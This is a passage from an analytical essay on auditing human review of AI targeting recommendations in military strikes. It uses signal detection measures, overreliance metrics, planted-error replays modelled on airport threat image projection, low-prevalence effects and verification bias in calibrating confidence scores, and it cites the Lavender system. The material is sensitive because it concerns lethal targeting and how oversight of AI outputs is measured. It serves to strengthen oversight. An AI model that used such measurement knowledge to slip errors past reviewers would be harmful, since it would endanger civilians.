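Signal detection theory turns the two shares into a measure of sensitivity, written d′, and a measure of bias, written c. If H is the share of wrong recommendations rejected and F is the share of right ones rejected, then

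d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones. A high c means a strong tendency to approve. The last row of the table comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The other rows are invented.

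| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nearly everything | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Rejects a tenth at random | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Strict | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Experts checking video ratings | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The lenient and strict reviewers have almost the same sensitivity, but their decisions would have very different results. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the strict reviewer stops 30 more wrong strikes than the lenient one but also loses 135 more valid targets. The strict reviewer is better if a wrongful strike is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed target.

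An auditor should publish both shares, because d′ can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, reanalysed a test in which 31 airport screeners had instructions to call more bags suspicious. Their d′ fell, although nothing had happened to their eyesight or training. One possible reason is that some weapons are much harder to spot than others. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a second measure, which gives less weight to false alarms:

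d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)], with s = 0.5.

On this measure, the strict reviewer scores 1.6 and the lenient one 1.0. Wrong targets probably vary in difficulty too, from an obvious school bus to a convincing decoy, so the strict reviewer may really be the better judge.

A reviewer can be right to reject a correctly identified target. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) include unfair outputs, as well as inaccurate ones, among the things an overseer should detect. A reviewer who refuses to strike a real launcher beside a full apartment block may be applying the law correctly. Reviewers therefore need to record why they rejected a target, or auditors will mistake good legal judgment for poor identification.

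How careful reviewers feel or look is a poor substitute for either share. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI coding agents, measures confidence and visible checking separately from "effective oversight", which requires a person to find and address a planted defect. By that standard, an officer who opens every image but still approves the wrong target has not provided effective oversight.

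### When a reviewer shares the aid's mistake

Researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed used what they call the traditional view, which counts every final decision that follows wrong advice. Another ten used a newer view, which counts such a decision only if the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) justifies this restriction on the grounds that nobody can infer that a person relied on the AI if the two already agreed.

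Suppose reviewers working alone would reject 60 of 100 wrong targets. After seeing the aid's recommendations, they keep 45 of those rejections and approve the other 55 targets. On the newer view, their "relative self-reliance" is 45 out of 60, or 75%. On the traditional view, their overreliance rate is 55%, which includes the 40 targets they would have approved without the aid.

The traditional figure is the right measure of whether review is safe, because the people in those 40 targets are dead under either definition. The newer figure helps in choosing a remedy. Hiding the aid's answer until the reviewer has decided could save at most 15 of the 55 targets. To save the other 40, reviewers would need better evidence or better training.

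Reviewers of strikes usually see the proposal first, so they have no initial answer to compare with their final one. Berger and colleagues had the same problem in some of their datasets, so they compared people who received advice with a separate group who didn't. In the example, the unaided group approves 40% of the wrong targets and the aided group approves 55%. Wrong advice therefore raises approvals by 15 points out of the 60 by which they could rise, which means reviewers accept it a quarter of the time. An armed force could run this comparison in an exercise by removing the aid's recommendations from half of the screens.

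### A ceiling on the errors caught

An auditor can sometimes show that review is failing without knowing which recommendations were wrong, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 20, they catch at most 20% of the errors, and at least 80 of the 980 approved recommendations are wrong.

In general, if e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and r is the share that reviewers reject, then

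share of errors caught ≤ r / e.

Evaluators can get the rejection rate from the software's logs. To estimate the error rate, a separate team could thoroughly investigate a random sample of proposals before reviewers see them. If the team found 30 wrong in a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. Even at 7%, reviewers who rejected 2% of all proposals would have caught at most 29% of the wrong ones.

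The Israeli army's sample suggested that 10% of Lavender's names were wrong. If that rate is right and reviewers rejected, say, 1% of the names, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

The error rate and the rejection rate must come from the same stage of review. If analysts have already discarded half of the wrong proposals, the commander's rejections must be compared with the errors that remain.

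A high ceiling doesn't show that reviewers catch many errors. If they reject 100 of the 1,000 proposals at random, their ceiling is 100%, but they catch only about ten of the 100 errors. To measure how many they catch, someone has to know in advance which proposals are wrong.

### Planted errors at airports

Airports have such a test, called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags it, the software displays a message that it was a test and records the result. In Europe, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass an examination before they return to work.

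Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. That may overstate how many real weapons they would find, because screeners who learn what a fake looks like may start searching for fakes. When 51 of the screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

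American airports also use role players who carry forbidden items through the checkpoint. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran these tests than when local staff had run them. Officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find role players whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The audit also found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no image-projection results for 2013.

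In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests, citing officials briefed on a government investigation. The inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress that the results of that year's covert testing were secret. The covert tests covered the whole checkpoint, which partly explains the contrast with 88%. In one test, a tester set off an alarm, and the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Similarly, analysts in a targeting cell could spot a doubtful image without the commander ever hearing about it, so a test should follow each planted error through to the final approval.

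### Planting errors without endangering anyone

An airport screener who misses a test image does no harm, because the bag contains no gun. A planted error in a live targeting queue could cause a real strike if the software failed to withdraw it in time. Armed forces should plant errors only in exercises or replays, on equipment that is not connected to weapons or firing units.

A replay could work like this:

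1. A team outside the unit collects old proposals whose true answers investigators have firmly established, including mistakes the aid really made.
2. The team adds new errors of known kinds, such as an outdated photograph, a grid reference for the building next door or a decoy filmed on a training range.
3. Each case appears on the normal screen with the score the aid would actually give it. Some of the wrong targets must have high scores.
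4. Reviewers work at their usual pace and can approve, reject or ask for more evidence.
5. The team calculates the share of wrong and right targets rejected, for each kind of error and each range of scores, and then shows reviewers what they missed.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the correct rating and 55% of those that were four points off. A test full of obvious errors, such as school buses labelled as tanks, would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch subtler ones.

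A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If a reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n independent planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, of about 3/n.

| Planted errors, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
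| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For ten errors, the shortcut gives a bound of 30%, which is too high, so the table uses the exact figure. A single miss among 60 errors raises the bound from 5% to about 8%. Most reviewers will miss more than one in 60, and a reviewer who misses 20 of 100 probably has a true miss rate between 13% and 29%. Sixty versions of the same decoy would provide much less evidence than 60 different errors, since a reviewer who recognizes one version will probably recognize them all.

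### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets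 are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran an experiment with 60 members of the public and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of an aid's errors when those errors are rare. If Wolfe's figures applied, reviewers of 1,000 proposals would miss 35 of the 500 errors made by an aid that was wrong half the time, and three of the ten made by an aid that was wrong 1% of the time. The more accurate aid is still far safer, but an official who assumed that reviewers still caught 93% of its errors would expect fewer than one wrong strike and might remove another safeguard as a result.

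Also, when an aid is very accurate, most rejections of its proposals are mistaken. If reviewers catch seven of the ten errors and reject 5% of the 990 correct proposals, they lose about 50 valid targets to stop seven wrong strikes. This is still worthwhile if a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, but commanders may disagree when seven out of eight rejections are wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people generally rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

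Inferring how strike reviewers behave from visual search studies is uncertain because the effect of rarity can depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward the common category when people learned after every answer whether they were right. In some tasks where people sort objects into categories without feedback, the shift reverses, and they begin to see the rare category in doubtful cases. Strike reviewers get little feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affected Wolfe's participants. An armed force could test this by varying the share of wrong targets in its replays.

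Planted errors might reduce the problem by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for the letters T and O among similar shapes, and mixed in extra trials that always contained one of the two. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The change for the other letter was small enough to be chance. Practice on one kind of planted error may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice another kind, such as an outdated map. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

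Test designers must trade a realistic error rate against the number of cases. If half of the replayed targets are wrong, 60 planted errors take only 120 cases, but reviewers will be unusually suspicious and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch. At a realistic 1%, the same 60 errors take 6,000 cases. At 72 seconds per case, a cell of 20 people would need a feasible six hours each. Each person would then see only about three errors, which is enough to measure the cell's performance but not an individual's.

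### Checking scores after strikes

Replays measure the reviewers, but to check the aid's scores in the field, auditors have to compare them with what the targets turned out to be, using the calibration measures that engineers apply before deployment. Auditors should choose the strikes at random and could draw on later video, site visits, hospital and burial records, captured documents and interviews with survivors.

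Even a perfect investigation of every strike would misrepresent the aid's accuracy, because it would leave out the proposals that reviewers rejected. Suppose 1,000 proposals have a score of 0.90 and 900 are valid, so the score is correct. Reviewers reject 80 of the 100 invalid proposals and 90 of the valid ones. Of the 830 targets struck, 810 are valid, or nearly 98%. An engineer who looked only at strikes would conclude that the aid was too cautious and raise the score to 0.98. Reviewers would then see 0.98 on proposals that are valid 90% of the time, and would probably reject fewer of them. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles the diagnosis.

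The strikes alone don't show how well reviewers catch errors. An auditor would know that 20 wrong targets got through and that reviewers rejected 170 proposals, but not how many of the rejected targets were valid. The reviewers could have caught anywhere from none of the errors, if all the rejected targets were valid, to 89% of them, if all were invalid.

An armed force can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch if it keeps investigating a random sample of the targets they reject. If 24 of 50 sampled targets prove invalid, about 82 of the 170 rejections were correct, and the reviewers caught roughly 80% of the errors. This takes drones and analysts that a commander would rather use on the next target. But without it, the force can't calibrate its aid on field data or tell a careful reviewer from a timid one.

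### Behaviour under test and disputed outcomes

Reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, and the contractor's results at American airports suggest that the effect can be large. If so, a bad result is more worrying, because performance on an ordinary night is probably worse. Testing could also make reviewers perform worse than usual. American screeners complained that parts of their annual examination made them anxious enough to do badly, and soldiers may be careless in a replay where nobody can die.

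Logs can be used to partly check whether replay results reflect live reviews. If reviewers spend 90 seconds on a replayed case but 20 seconds on a live one, as an officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets, the test result doesn't describe their normal work. Similar times and rejection rates in both settings would make the result more believable, especially if the unit runs replays often enough for them to become routine.

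Planting errors in test cases partly answers the other objection, that nobody agrees on the truth in war, because the team that moved a grid reference knows it is wrong. This works much less well for errors about who belongs to an armed group, because a test designer can film a decoy but can't easily create a case in which a man's phone records look like a courier's and he is certainly innocent.

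For real strikes, auditors can sometimes show that confidence scores are too high without settling every disputed case. Suppose they examine 300 strikes with an average score of 0.94, so about 18 targets should be invalid. They find 240 valid and 30 invalid, and can't settle the other 30, so the error rate is between 10% and 20%. Even if every disputed target was valid, 30 or more errors would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the scores were right and the errors were unrelated, so the scores are too high.

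Some disputes are about definitions, such as whether a police officer employed by Hamas counts as a fighter, and more investigation won't settle them. Auditors can calculate and publish the error rate under each definition. They should judge each case without seeing the AI's confidence score, because a score of 0.97 may sway them toward agreeing that the target was a fighter.
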